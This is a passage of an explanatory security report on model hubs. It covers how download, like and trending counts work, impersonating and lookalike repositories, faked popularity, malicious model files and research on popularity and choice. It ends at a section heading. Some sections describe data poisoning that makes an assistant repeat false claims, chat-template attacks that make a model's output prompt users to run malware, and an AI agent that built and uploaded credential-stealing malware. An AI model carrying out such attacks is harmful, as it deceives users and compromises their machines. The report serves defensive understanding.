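# Trust signals, impersonation and faked popularity on AI model hubs

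## What does a model hub show you before you download?

A model hub is a website where people publish and download AI models and datasets. Hugging Face is the best known, and others include ModelScope, Kaggle and Ollama. A model is mostly a very large file of weights, the numbers produced by training a neural network, plus some smaller configuration files. A dataset is usually a table of text, images or sound for training or testing models. Laboratories that give their work away put it on a hub, and other people build on it because downloading a trained model costs almost nothing compared with training one.

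Each model or dataset has its own repository, which contains its files, their version history and a description page. Hugging Face builds its repositories on Git, a system for tracking changes to code, so every change has an identifier and older versions stay available. In a repository address such as "openai/privacy-filter", the first part is the namespace, the account that owns the repository, and the second part is the repository's name. The account may belong to one person or to an organization whose members publish under a shared name.

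Most people who download from a hub have never met the uploader, and nobody can tell much by looking at a file of weights. So they rely on trust signals, such as a familiar name, a badge or a large number of downloads. A trust signal is anything visible before download that people take as evidence that a repository is genuine or good.

### What a hub holds, and who puts it there

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 for particular ways of hiding an attack in a model file. The scan covered 3,273,389 repositories and found five malicious models. Hugging Face's own dataset listing shows 1,130,423 datasets, and is a better guide than the figure of 500,000 in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced NVIDIA's agreement to buy the company for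 about $12.9 billion. Huang also reports that the hub has more than 18 million users.

Anyone can open an account and publish a repository without an editor's approval, and it is hard to see how editors could review them all at the present rate of growth. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, the hub grew from 2.43 million public model repositories to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, and from 711,000 datasets to one million. It added roughly 2,500 models and 1,400 datasets a day.

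Most models on Hugging Face get few downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year report, reports that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put the share under 200 at only about half. Lifetime counts do not fall, and the hub did not add nearly enough models between the reports to explain the increase, so the two presumably counted differently. On either figure, 200 downloads put a model ahead of at least half the hub, so an uploader needs few downloads to make a model look established.

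### A dataset page, item by item

People looking for a dataset usually start with a list. Hugging Face can sort its list by trending rank, which orders repositories by recent attention. Each entry shows the repository's address, the date of its last change, often its number of rows, and its downloads and likes. On one day in autumn 2026, the top entry was "Angais/pixel-art-atlas-1.4m", with about 57,600 downloads and 483 likes. Datasets from Nvidia, Tencent and Google appeared a few places below it in the same format. A dataset can also rank high before many people have downloaded it. In a log of trending datasets on Hugging Face from 24 April 2024, the first had 753 likes and 65 downloads in the month, and the second had 205 likes and no downloads.

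Clicking on an entry opens the repository's page. For example, the page for *tmax-sft*, a dataset from the non-profit research laboratory Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), shows the address "allenai/tmax-sft" at the top, beside a like button with a count of 1. The "sft" usually stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The page also has a button for following the organization, which has about 6,160 followers. Labels below it show the data type (text), language (English), size (between 10,000 and 100,000 rows) and open-data licence, and one links to a research paper. Tabs lead to the dataset card (the hub's name for the description page), a viewer for browsing the rows, the files with their version history, and a discussion board. An organization may also have a badge, which the hub grants after checking its identity, typically through proof that it controls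 a certain web domain.

A visitor who trusts this dataset is relying almost entirely on the account name, "allenai", and has to know already that the institute now called Ai2 uses that name on the hub. The dataset has only one like, and the followers shown are the account's, so they would appear on anything else it published.

It also matters who supplies each item. The hub supplies only the badge. The uploader picks the repository name, writes the card, states the licence and links the paper, and a stranger could copy all of that in a few minutes. Likes and downloads come from other accounts and computers, which may not belong to other people.

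Hugging Face keeps much the same information in a form that programs can read. Its record for "mlabonne/open-perfectblend", a dataset of instructions for training assistants, holds the account name, 183 likes, a trending score of 1, the date of the last change (15 January 2025), the description, and a string of letters and digits that identifies the current version. The AI Wire notes that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on a user's behalf, now call the hub directly, so they may choose some models or datasets without a person ever seeing the page.

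### One line of code

Looking at the page is optional in any case. A person who knows a repository's address can fetch it from the command line, and Hugging Face's *Downloading datasets* gives this example for a collection of chat dialogues:

`hf download HuggingFaceH4/ultrachat_200k --repo-type dataset`

The line identifies the model only by its address, and the program that runs it doesn't check any badge, like count or description. The line also doesn't specify a version, so the hub sends the newest one. Whoever controls the "HuggingFaceH4" namespace therefore decides what gets downloaded each time someone runs the line.

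People copy such lines from tutorials, papers and each other's scripts. Whoever wrote a tutorial may have checked the repository carefully two years ago, but a reader who pastes the line into a terminal relies on that judgement without seeing the evidence for it or what has happened to the account since.

### Who published it, is it good, is it safe

Visitors use trust signals to settle three different questions, and they tend to settle them all at a glance.

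The account name and badge help indicate who published a model or dataset. To judge whether it is any good, people look at downloads, likes and trending rank, assuming that others have tried it and kept using it. That assumption is shaky because the counters do not record whether anyone was satisfied. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* explains that everything one internet address fetches within five minutes counts as one dataset download. The count goes up whether the person trained a model on the data or deleted it the same day.

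A model page tells visitors least about whether the files are safe, although a mistake about safety has the worst consequences. Hugging Face lists malware scanning among its security features. Beyond that, people mostly infer safety from the publisher's name and the download count, assuming that a well-known laboratory would not publish a virus and that thousands of users would have noticed one. These inferences are reasonable but limited, because the name may not belong to the laboratory the visitor has in mind, and a download count can rise for a long time before anyone looks inside the files. Safety and popularity also differ from quality, since a safe dataset can be worthless and a student with no followers can publish a good one.

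### Four routes for an attacker

Somebody who wants strangers to download a harmful repository can work on these signals in four ways.

An attacker can use a lookalike name that people may mistake for another address, either a small misspelling (typosquatting) or a plausible variation. Attackers can also impersonate a known person or organization by using its name, its logo or a copy of its description page. They can fake popularity by using scripts or bought accounts to add downloads, likes or followers. If an earlier owner has given up an account name, an attacker may be able to register it again, so that old links and code lead to the attacker's files.

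Sina's *HuggingFace现山寨OpenAI模型项目，内含恶意木马* (2026) relays a finding by HiddenLayer, an AI security company, that a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" posed as an OpenAI project and carried a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one. Its name differs from "openai/privacy-filter" only in the namespace, the part before the slash. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported a wave of counterfeit Qwen2 models on Hugging Face in October. Qwen2 belongs to the Qwen model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. One of the most popular counterfeits contained no neural network, and people who thought they were running Qwen2 were mining cryptocurrency for somebody else.

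A famous name under an unfamiliar account is normal on a model hub, because people constantly convert, compress and retrain each other's models and keep the original name so that others can find the result. The AI Wire reports that Qwen itself published 54 of the 28,531 repositories that convert Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer. The "open-perfectblend" dataset is likewise an open reproduction of a dataset that other people described in a paper, and it is labeled as one on its card. Accepting only official accounts would exclude a lot of honest work, and dishonest uploads are hard to spot partly because so many honest ones also carry a famous name under an unfamiliar account.

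Unlike the other routes, re-registration does not require the attacker to fool a visitor to the page. The victim chose the model long ago, or copied the choice from someone who did, and the address exactly matches the original.

### Code that runs and data that teaches

What a bad repository does after download depends on whether it holds malicious code or poisoned data.

Malicious code in a model repository acts on the user's own machine, and the user may have to do very little to start it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the security company JFrog into a new account that published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" in November 2026. The name suggests a retrained copy of one of Meta's Llama models, but the repository held a program for stealing passwords and keys instead of weights. A model repository normally includes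 a configuration file that tells the loading software which kind of network to build. This one directed the software to Python files that the attacker had written. Loading software requires permission before it runs code from a repository, but many people grant it by habit with a setting called `trust_remote_code`. With that setting on, the theft began before the software read any weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it and stole from its own operator, which turned out to be an AI agent. Five hours later the same account, now renamed, published another model, and the hub showed no warning for that one. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

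Dataset repositories can also contain programs, so they can carry this danger too. Hugging Face mentions in passing that some have contained a script that loads the data from elsewhere.

In data poisoning, an attacker places examples in the training data so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose a dataset holds 50,000 questions with example answers, and a few hundred of the questions mention a certain product and have answers that make a false claim about it. If someone downloads the dataset and trains an assistant on it, nothing odd happens on their computer, because the attack doesn't need to run a program. Training works as it should, adjusting the weights to make the example answers more likely, and the resulting assistant may repeat the false claim whenever the product comes up. The harm then falls on the assistant's users, perhaps months later, who have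 never heard of the dataset.

A scanner can look for malicious code, since a program that steals passwords has to contain instructions for doing so. Poisoned rows in a dataset are ordinary sentences, and each may look harmless. Removing malware stops it on that machine, though the damage from what it has already stolen remains. Deleting a poisoned dataset has no effect on a model already trained on it.

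Düzgün describes attacks that leave a model's weights untouched but use its chat template, a small script that prepares each conversation for the model, to add instructions the user never sees. As a result, the model's output includes a request to run a command that starts the malware.

Most of the attacks that investigators have documented on hubs involve malicious code, and most were in model repositories. Attackers could spread a poisoned dataset just as well under a lookalike name or a re-registered account, but investigators have not yet recorded a pattern of this.

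## How do people choose among datasets and models?

A copied name or an inflated download count helps an attacker only if people choose by names and counts. Practitioners say that they do. Most downloads on Hugging Face go to very few repositories, but this doesn't show that high counts persuade people, because good models would attract downloads even if nobody could see the counts. Researchers have tested directly whether high counts influence people's choices of songs and software packages, and got different results for each.

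### What practitioners say they look at

The most detailed account is *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023), which interviewed 12 people who used Hugging Face. The study is now fairly old; the site hosted a little over 60,000 models at the time and hosts more than three million today. The interviewees described similar routines. They worked out what the task required and whether an existing model could do it, picked one or more candidates, retrained them on their own data, compared the results and put the best one into use.

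Almost all the interview participants stressed popularity when they discussed picking candidate models. The interviewers also asked about quality and maintenance, which, like popularity, people consider when they choose ordinary software. One participant said that a model with "lots of downloads" could be a good starting point, and another expected popular models to be better maintained. Participants disagreed about the importance of maintenance, because someone who plans to retrain a model may not care whether its author still fixes problems.

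Participants also commonly picked models from large technology companies such as Google and Meta because they trusted those companies to have cleaned the training data carefully. Jiang and colleagues count an organization's reputation as part of a model's provenance, or how far a user can trace its origin. They did not measure whether a known publisher matters more to users than a high download count, and the two probably occur together most of the time.

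Ten of the 12 complained about missing information, and nine about models that performed worse than their authors claimed. Only three raised security or privacy. More might do so today, after several years of malware on the hubs. The low number makes sense for people who routinely test accuracy, because those tests quickly reveal a model that works badly but would not catch one that works well and also steals passwords.

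These 12 were unusually experienced. The researchers had written to the users with the most published models, and those who replied had published between 4 and 2,500 each. Someone following a tutorial presumably looks less closely. For ordinary software, *What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Valente, 2018) surveyed 791 developers about GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Three out of four said they consider a project's stars, GitHub's version of likes, before using or contributing to it. But both studies rely on self-reports, and people don't always know what swayed them.

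### Choosing a dataset

There is less evidence on how people choose datasets. Researchers have mostly counted how often datasets appear in published papers instead of asking people how they picked them. In every field that *DataFinder* (2023) covers, more than half of the papers using a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a moving car.

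Researchers have good reason to test a new method on the dataset everybody else uses, since they can then compare their results with earlier ones. *FINALLY* (2026), a paper on choosing datasets for research on recommender systems (software that suggests films or products), acknowledges this advantage but adds that popularity does not make a dataset suitable for a particular question. It also notes that papers in the field often do not explain why they chose their datasets.

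Comparability matters much less for post-training datasets, the collections of instructions, answers or preferences used to turn a base model into an assistant. A company training an assistant needs data that teach the right things, even if its competitors use different data. It remains unclear how people judge this from a dataset page.

Popular datasets tend to be well documented. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analyzed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face and found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five sections that the hub's community recommends, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) advises developers to prefer well-documented datasets, look through the data by hand, and check the card against the original source, since cards on Hugging Face can contain important errors.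 People probably check whether a card is complete more often than they read through the data, because checking the card takes a minute and reading the data can take days.

### Most repositories get almost no attention

By The AI Wire's count, 1.5% of repositories account for nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads. Downloads are unevenly distributed even within that group. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 49.6% of all model downloads to just 2,875 models.

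Downloads are also concentrated within a single task. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,207 models for sentiment analysis, which here means sorting text into positive, negative and neutral. The top 100 had over 99.99% of the downloads. *PTMPicker* (2025) covers 253,561 models that had a description. Of these, 87,022 had no downloads in the previous month, and only 5,069 (2%) had at least 2,000.

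Likes are scarce as well. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined Hugging Face as of 28 February 2026, excluding models less than about six months old and repositories under 300 MiB, which often contain no model. Of the 967,002 that remained, only 66,909 had two or more likes. About 93% had one like or none, so visitors can learn almost nothing about most repositories from their like counts.

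Download and like counts also rank models differently. Among the 66,909 models, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between the two, on a scale where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. One reason is that many repositories hold compressed copies of well-known models. These copies made up 31.1% of the models with few likes but only 14.7% of those with many, while their share was nearly the same among models with few and many downloads. Wu and colleagues suggest that people download a compressed copy to run it and don't see it as a separate work that deserves a like. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), which compares the most downloaded and most liked text-generating models, recommends considering both figures alongside test results.

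### Popular models are well described but only slightly better

People who choose a model by its popularity may not get a good one, because popularity is only weakly related to quality. Kadasi and colleagues tested the 500 most downloaded sentiment models in their study. The seven tests used tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences about finance, divided by difficulty. Models with more downloads tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.27 on six of the tests and negligible on the seventh. For likes, it was 0.13 to 0.19 on the same six. A separate test on 1,000 Reddit comments gave similar figures.

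The researchers also retrained the models on material from the same sources before testing them, which is closer to what Jiang's interviewees did. After this retraining, the more popular models did slightly worse on the easier texts and slightly better on the hard ones.

The true link may be somewhat stronger than these numbers suggest. One of the study's examples of undeserved popularity is "oliverguhr/german-sentiment-bert", which ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by score on the easier tweets. The model is for German and the tweets are in English, so its low score doesn't show that its users chose badly. The models below the top 100 together have less than 0.01% of the downloads, so their order must be partly accidental. Hugging Face warns researchers that download counts are less reliable for fine-grained rankings. Still, the results don't suggest that sorting by downloads would reliably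 find the best model for a task.

Popularity is much more closely correlated with documentation. For the same 500 models, four annotators checked 39 items on each model's card. The share of items with full information had a correlation of 0.62 with download rank, but at most 0.23 with performance. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern across models of all kinds. The median card had 451 words in the top 10% of models by downloads, compared with 234 in the bottom 80%.

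They also trained a program to identify popular models from 26 features of a repository, such as the length of its card, its links to papers and the size of its files. Given one popular and one unpopular model, the program would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time, although none of the features measures how well a model works.

A long card may not itself attract downloads. Kadasi and colleagues note that developers of a popular model have more reason to write one. Well-known laboratories may also write thorough cards but attract users for other reasons. A model can also be popular without a card. Jiang and colleagues found that the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face, with 6.9 million downloads a month, had none.

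A high test score on a model's card is also weak evidence of how the model will do on somebody else's texts. About 60% of the sentiment models had no score on their cards, and about 88% of the rest did worse when Kadasi and colleagues tested them. They call this overstatement, which seems a little harsh, since they may have used different texts and models usually do worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Does a high count make people choose?

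Testing whether visible popularity changes what people do requires showing it to some people and hiding it from others. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did this with 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download any of 48 listed songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

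The researchers randomly assigned the people who saw download counts to eight separate "worlds". Each world started with every count at zero and kept its own counts. Since the songs were the same and the participants were similar, a song could do much better in one world than in another only because of chance and people following each other. The researchers used the choices of people who saw no counts to measure the songs' quality.

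In all eight worlds, downloads were spread less evenly across songs than in the group that saw no download counts. Success was also harder to predict, because different songs became popular in different worlds. Quality still mattered somewhat. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a randomly ordered grid and then in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The sorted column made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable. Model hubs also let visitors sort their lists by number of downloads.

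In a later music market experiment with 12,207 participants, researchers reversed the true popularity ranking, so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs recovered in the long run, but popularity reflected appeal less well than it would have without the deception.

In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed data from the music market, separating the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it afterwards. Popularity affected only the decision to listen. After hearing a song, people seem to have decided whether to download it based on their own taste.

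Other websites show similar effects. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues with more than 100,000 comments on a discussion site. Comments that started with a false upvote attracted more upvotes, while readers tended to counteract false downvotes. *Long Tail or Steep Tail?* reports a field experiment on a site that lists wedding businesses. The most popular businesses gained further when customers could easily see what earlier visitors had clicked on.

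The evidence on software conflicts. *Informational cascades and software adoption on the Internet* (2009) found distinct jumps and drops in users' choices of software when a product's download ranking changed. The study was observational, so another event, such as a good review elsewhere, could have affected both the ranking and the choices.

In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) ran a randomized experiment on Python packages, which are bundles of reusable code that developers download from a registry called PyPI. In May 2023 they took 622 new packages with a public GitHub page and picked 100 at random to receive stars from people they knew. They also bought 50 extra stars for each of 25 packages in that group. Compared with the untouched packages, the median gain was 19 stars for packages without bought stars and 69 for those with them. Over the following months, they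 detected no effect on downloads or on other activity, such as people copying the code to work on it.

In their second experiment, they inflated downloads instead. They chose 4,814 of 23,916 packages at random and had a script download each one 100 times. Afterwards, the typical package in this group attracted no more downloads than before, and its GitHub page gained no extra stars.

These experiments come closest to the situation on a model hub, but they do not rule out an effect. Only 25 packages received the larger number of stars, and downloads vary so much that the second experiment could not exclude a fairly large rise in the average. It is also unclear how many developers consult the public logs where the added downloads appeared. More importantly, Shen and Sood kept the numbers low to keep packages off GitHub's list of trending projects. Their experiments therefore provide little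 evidence about what happens when a higher count moves a repository up a sorted list, which is where the music market showed the strongest influence.

Shen and Sood think developers may be harder to sway than music listeners. Developers have a reason to look closely at a package, because a bad one can break their program, and they can read its documentation and see how often its maintainers update the code. Many also know that stars are for sale. As support, Shen and Sood cite the Muchnik experiment, in which false upvotes had no effect on posts about information technology.

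People who use a model hub have much the same reasons to be careful as people choosing software packages, but they can inspect less. A developer can, at least in principle, read a package's code but not a file of weights, and testing a model properly takes time and computing power. Popularity probably sways hub users more than it sways people choosing packages and less than it sways teenagers choosing songs. Confirming this would require a randomized experiment on a hub.

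### When it makes sense to follow others

Someone who needs a model quickly cannot test 1,207 candidates. Starting with the most downloaded is a sensible way to save time. If thousands of people have used a model, some have probably run into its faults, and people would probably stop using one that crashed or produced nonsense. Jiang's interviewees used download counts to decide which models to test.

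Sometimes the best choice for someone is to copy the previous person's choice, regardless of their own evidence. The 2009 software study calls this situation an informational cascade.

Suppose that two datasets look alike, and that anyone who examines them has a two-in-three chance of identifying the better one. People choose in turn, and each can see what the earlier ones chose. If the first two both pick dataset A, the third should pick A as well, even if their own examination favors B, because two opinions outweigh one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third one's choice and is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the third. (This assumes that people go by their own judgement when the evidence is tied.)

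The crowd settles on the better dataset four times out of five, so copying works better than judging alone, which is right two times out of three. But one time in five, everybody after the first few people ends up with the worse dataset. In either case, a count of 10,000 downloads reflects little more than two people's opinions. If 10,000 people had judged separately, the majority would almost never be wrong.

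Real crowds are less uniform than this. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover when many people follow the crowd but a substantial number choose what is best. The choices of this second group give others a reason to switch, and the better option may eventually take the lead. The best songs in the upside-down music market recovered too. Recovery requires that enough people try the less popular option and can tell that it is better.

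Hub users can often tell which of two models is more accurate, so the crowd may well correct its own mistakes about quality. Mistakes about safety are harder to correct this way. A listener who tries a bad song because it looks popular loses only a few minutes, and helps correct the ranking by not downloading it. Someone who tries a malicious model may find out only after the damage is done, and if the music market is any guide, popularity influences the decision to try it.

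Users of a poisoned dataset would probably not notice the poisoning, and might recommend the dataset to colleagues. Their downloads would add to its download count, even if none of them had read more than a few rows.

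## What do downloads, likes and trending ranks measure?

Hugging Face's download count measures requests for certain files. One person can make thousands of them, and software makes many automatically. Likes better reflect the number of people interested in a model, because each one requires a logged-in account and a click. The trending rank seems to depend mainly on recent likes, although Hugging Face has not published the formula.

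### How the hub counts model downloads

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub adds one download whenever a computer requests one of certain "query files" in a model's repository, usually `config.json`, the model's configuration file. It doesn't count every file because a repository can hold dozens of them, since uploaders often split large models into pieces or offer them in several formats. If every file counted, a model in 40 pieces would gain 40 downloads each time somebody fetched it.

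The download count includes both GET requests, which ask for a file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for its headers, a few lines of information such as the file's size and version. Loading software often sends a HEAD request to check whether the copy already on the computer is up to date, and fetches nothing if it is. Someone who downloaded a model once and starts the same program every morning may therefore add to the count every day. The count doesn't show how many requests led to someone fetching the weights.

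Some kinds of model are counted differently. A software library can specify its own query files, and anyone can propose a rule for a library that lacks one. In GGUF repositories, every model file counts because each normally holds a complete model. A person who copies a whole repository with eight compressed versions adds eight downloads, though Hugging Face expects most people to take only one. Repositories for diffusers, a library for generating images, have another rule. A GGUF model and an image generator with the same count may therefore have had different numbers of users.

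The counting rules can also miss real downloads. In the Hugging Face forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher complained that people were downloading a model but its counter wasn't moving. The hub counted requests for `config.yaml`, a file the model didn't use. The counter started working after the publisher changed the model to require that file.

### How the hub counts dataset downloads

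For datasets, Hugging Face counts everything one IP address fetches within five minutes as a single download. HEAD requests count here too.

Before September 2024, the hub counted dataset downloads only through calls to `load_dataset`, a function in Hugging Face's `datasets` library for Python. This left out downloads made in a browser or with another tool, but included datasets whose files were stored elsewhere if the repository had a script to load them. An older dataset's all-time total presumably combines downloads counted under the old and new rules, so it is hard to compare with a newer dataset's total.

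A day has 288 five-minute periods, so one address that keeps returning can register up to 288 downloads a day, or 8,640 in thirty days, unless Hugging Face has an undisclosed filter that removes them. The dataset at the top of the trending list one day in autumn 2026 had about 57,600 downloads. Seven addresses could produce more than that in a month, although nothing suggests that this dataset got its downloads that way.

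People can produce such numbers without meaning to. Some training software streams a dataset, fetching each part shortly before using it instead of saving the whole dataset first. A training run that streams for three days could register up to 864 downloads, the same number as if 864 people had each fetched the dataset once. A slow connection may have a similar effect. If thousands of small files take an hour to arrive, the rule as written would allow up to 12 downloads.

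The five-minute rule also undercounts downloads when many people share one internet address, as they often do at universities and companies. If 30 students download the same dataset at the start of a class, the counter may go up by only one.

### Tests and cloud jobs that download again and again

Software projects commonly rerun their tests after every change to the code, often on a temporary cloud machine that is deleted afterwards. Each new machine starts with no saved files, so any test that needs a model has to download it again. A project that makes 50 changes a day and tests each on 10 machines would add 15,000 downloads to the model's public count in 30 days, and its developers may not know they are affecting it.

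*Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests download OPT-125M, a small model that few people use. Models from before 2023 also have a disproportionate share of Hugging Face's raw downloads, which the paper attributes to outdated software that keeps loading them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open language models, reports that tests, bots and repeated downloads inflate the figures for small models in particular. Developers may also choose one small model of an unusual design to test their software's support for every model of that design.

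Cloud services can make the download count overstate or understate how much a model is used. A company may rent extra machines when its service is busy, and each may download the model from Hugging Face when it starts. Another company may download the same model once and keep its own copy, and Lambert and Brand note that a large deployment of this kind can count as a single download. The two companies could have equally many customers but different download counts because their engineers set up storage differently.

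Traffic of this kind probably accounts for much of the largest download counts. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The first, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It had 255.4 million downloads in thirty days, or about 99 a second. Only one of the top ten was labeled as a text generator, and it was also small. In llama-anon's *Report*, a user asked whether a different model's 758 million downloads in a month meant that the counter was broken.

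Hugging Face's own services have also raised download counts. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a newly uploaded private model already had about 11 downloads. An employee confirmed that the site's hosted service for running models was raising the count, and offered to see whether the company could exclude it. Coding agents are a newer source of automated traffic. Hugging Face reports that they have made tens of millions of requests to the hub, though these include searches and uploads as well as downloads.

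For at least some models, repeat requests must make up most of the public download count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted at most one download per user per day, using internal logs available to it because several of its authors work at Hugging Face. It found 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. In the data for *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), the highest public all-time count for a single model was already 2.17 billion by March 2025. Friedman's 3,000 models had 2.81 billion downloads in one month of 2026. These figures cover different periods, and use of the hub has grown quickly, so they don't show exactly how much of the public count is repetition.

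Counting at most one download per user per day still includes downloads by a test that runs every morning. For some analyses, the paper therefore counted only downloads in a model's first year, before old software came to dominate the traffic.

Raw counts can still be useful for broad comparisons. Lambert and Brand removed unexplained spikes from their older data and found that Hugging Face downloads showed the same trends as their other usage data, including the amount of text that open models processed through OpenRouter, which gives paying users access to many models. Downloads are therefore reasonable evidence that people use Qwen models more than Mistral's. They are much weaker evidence for choosing between two datasets with 900 and 2,000 downloads, because one person's cloud job could account for the whole difference.

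### Monthly counts, all-time counts and private logs

The standard download figure on Hugging Face covers the last 30 days, so it falls when interest fades. The hub also keeps an all-time total, which should only rise.

In June 2026, the all-time download totals of some models fell. A forum user who was recording them every day described the problem in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. Between 8 and 13 June, the total for Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, and the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 6.7 million to 6.0 million. Another user suggested several possible causes, including a fault, a correction of old data and the removal of bot traffic, but pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell which. Hugging Face replied that it knew about the issue and was working on it.

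The same thread lists earlier problems with the download counters. In June 2025, Hugging Face staff acknowledged a bug that had affected updates to the monthly and all-time figures. In November 2025 and April 2026, users reported models stuck at zero downloads.

Hugging Face's spring and mid-year 2026 reports gave very different shares of models with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Falling download totals might explain some of the difference, but drops of 4% to 10%, like those in the thread, would be far too small to explain most of it.

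Organizations on Hugging Face's paid plans can see usage data about their own repositories that people deciding whether to download them can't. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a dashboard with a daily history for each repository, but warns that its download figures are "**not** deduplicated by user". For an extra charge, organizations on the Enterprise Plus plan can get a log of individual requests, which lists a scrambled account or address identifier, the country, the software used, and the request type (GET or HEAD). The organization can use this log to estimate how many different users it has and to exclude requests that only check for updates.

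Even these logs record only the download, not whether anyone trained a model on the data or whether the result was any good. A publisher writing as James in *Analytics for model downloads* had a model with a million downloads but couldn't answer when people asked how others were using it.

### What a like costs

Anyone with a free account can like a repository by clicking a button, without downloading anything first. Each account can like a repository only once, and a script that loads a model every hour does not add to its likes.

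Likes are a somewhat better record of human interest than downloads. Wu and colleagues treat likes as explicit appreciation, whereas downloads include automated requests. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) also found that likes correlated more strongly than downloads (0.66 versus 0.29) with whether people used a model in Spaces, the small applications that users host on Hugging Face. Part of the reason may be that likes and Spaces both come from people who spend time on the site. Neither likes nor Spaces capture a company that runs a model on its own servers, and an impressive demonstration may also bring a model more likes.

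It isn't obvious what a like means. The person may be recommending a model that has worked well for them, saving it to find later, or congratulating a colleague. Models from well-known laboratories get likes quickly after release, before many people could have tested them properly. One person can also like the same model several times by using different accounts.

### What is known about the trending rank

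Hugging Face has not said exactly how it calculates the trending rank. In the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a user asked about downloads, updates and likes, and the only reply was that the answer is probably not public.

There is fairly good evidence that likes matter most for trending rank. Sylvain Lesage of Hugging Face published a daily log of the top 20 trending models, datasets and Spaces. According to its description, the trending repositories reflect the likes users gave in the last week, and some users might be tempted to generate fake likes.

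Individual scores fit this account. In July 2025 the model Kimi-K2-Instruct had 479 likes, 13,356 downloads and a trending score of 479. The model was newly published, so all its likes were recent, and a count of recent likes would give the same score. The older dataset "open-perfectblend" had 183 likes but a trending score of 1, which would fit if nearly all its likes were old. Two examples can't establish the formula, and Hugging Face may have changed it since.

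Publishers have noticed that downloads don't seem to improve a dataset's trending rank much. LukeNeumann (2024) had a dataset of Oregon coast video that ranked third among trending video datasets with about 700 downloads. Over two days its downloads rose to more than 2,000, yet it fell to the third or fourth page of the list. Another user replied that a dataset with over 4,000 downloads in a month but only a few likes had never trended, and guessed that the rank combined downloads and likes. A rank based only on recent likes would also explain both cases.

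If this is right, a high trending rank shows that a repository has recently caught the attention of people with accounts, not that they have used it. Wu and colleagues found that few models ever collect more than one like. A few dozen likes in a week would therefore put a model ahead of nearly everything else on the hub.

### How other sites count

Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers, shows a running total of downloads, which it calls "pulls", for all versions of a model combined. Llama 3.1, for instance, had 114.1 million pulls across 93 versions in three sizes. Hugging Face would spread these versions over many repositories, so the two sites' figures can't be compared. Lambert and Brand write that Hugging Face's figures also miss people who get their models from ModelScope.

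Kaggle records views as well as downloads, so you can see what share of visitors downloaded a dataset. Users can also vote for datasets, which earn a bronze medal at 5 votes, silver at 20 and gold at 50. Votes from novices don't count towards medals, so a new account's vote counts for less than its like would on Hugging Face.

Some sites for research data count downloads more strictly. DataCite, which provides permanent identifiers for datasets, shows figures that exclude known robots and double clicks and count each user session once. The Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX), a site for sharing data about crises, counts a user's downloads of the same file at most once a day, according to its page *Where can I see how popular an organisations datasets are*. A user who fetched a single-file dataset every five minutes for thirty days would add 30 downloads on HDX, compared with up to 8,640 on Hugging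 Face.

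## Has popularity been faked, and did it work?

Attackers have faked popularity on Hugging Face, and at least one malicious repository topped the trending list with figures that were almost certainly inflated. It is much harder to tell whether this brought them victims, because the download counter doesn't separate fake downloads from real ones. The best measurements come from GitHub, where bought stars seem to attract some real stars for less than two months.

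### First place in under 18 hours

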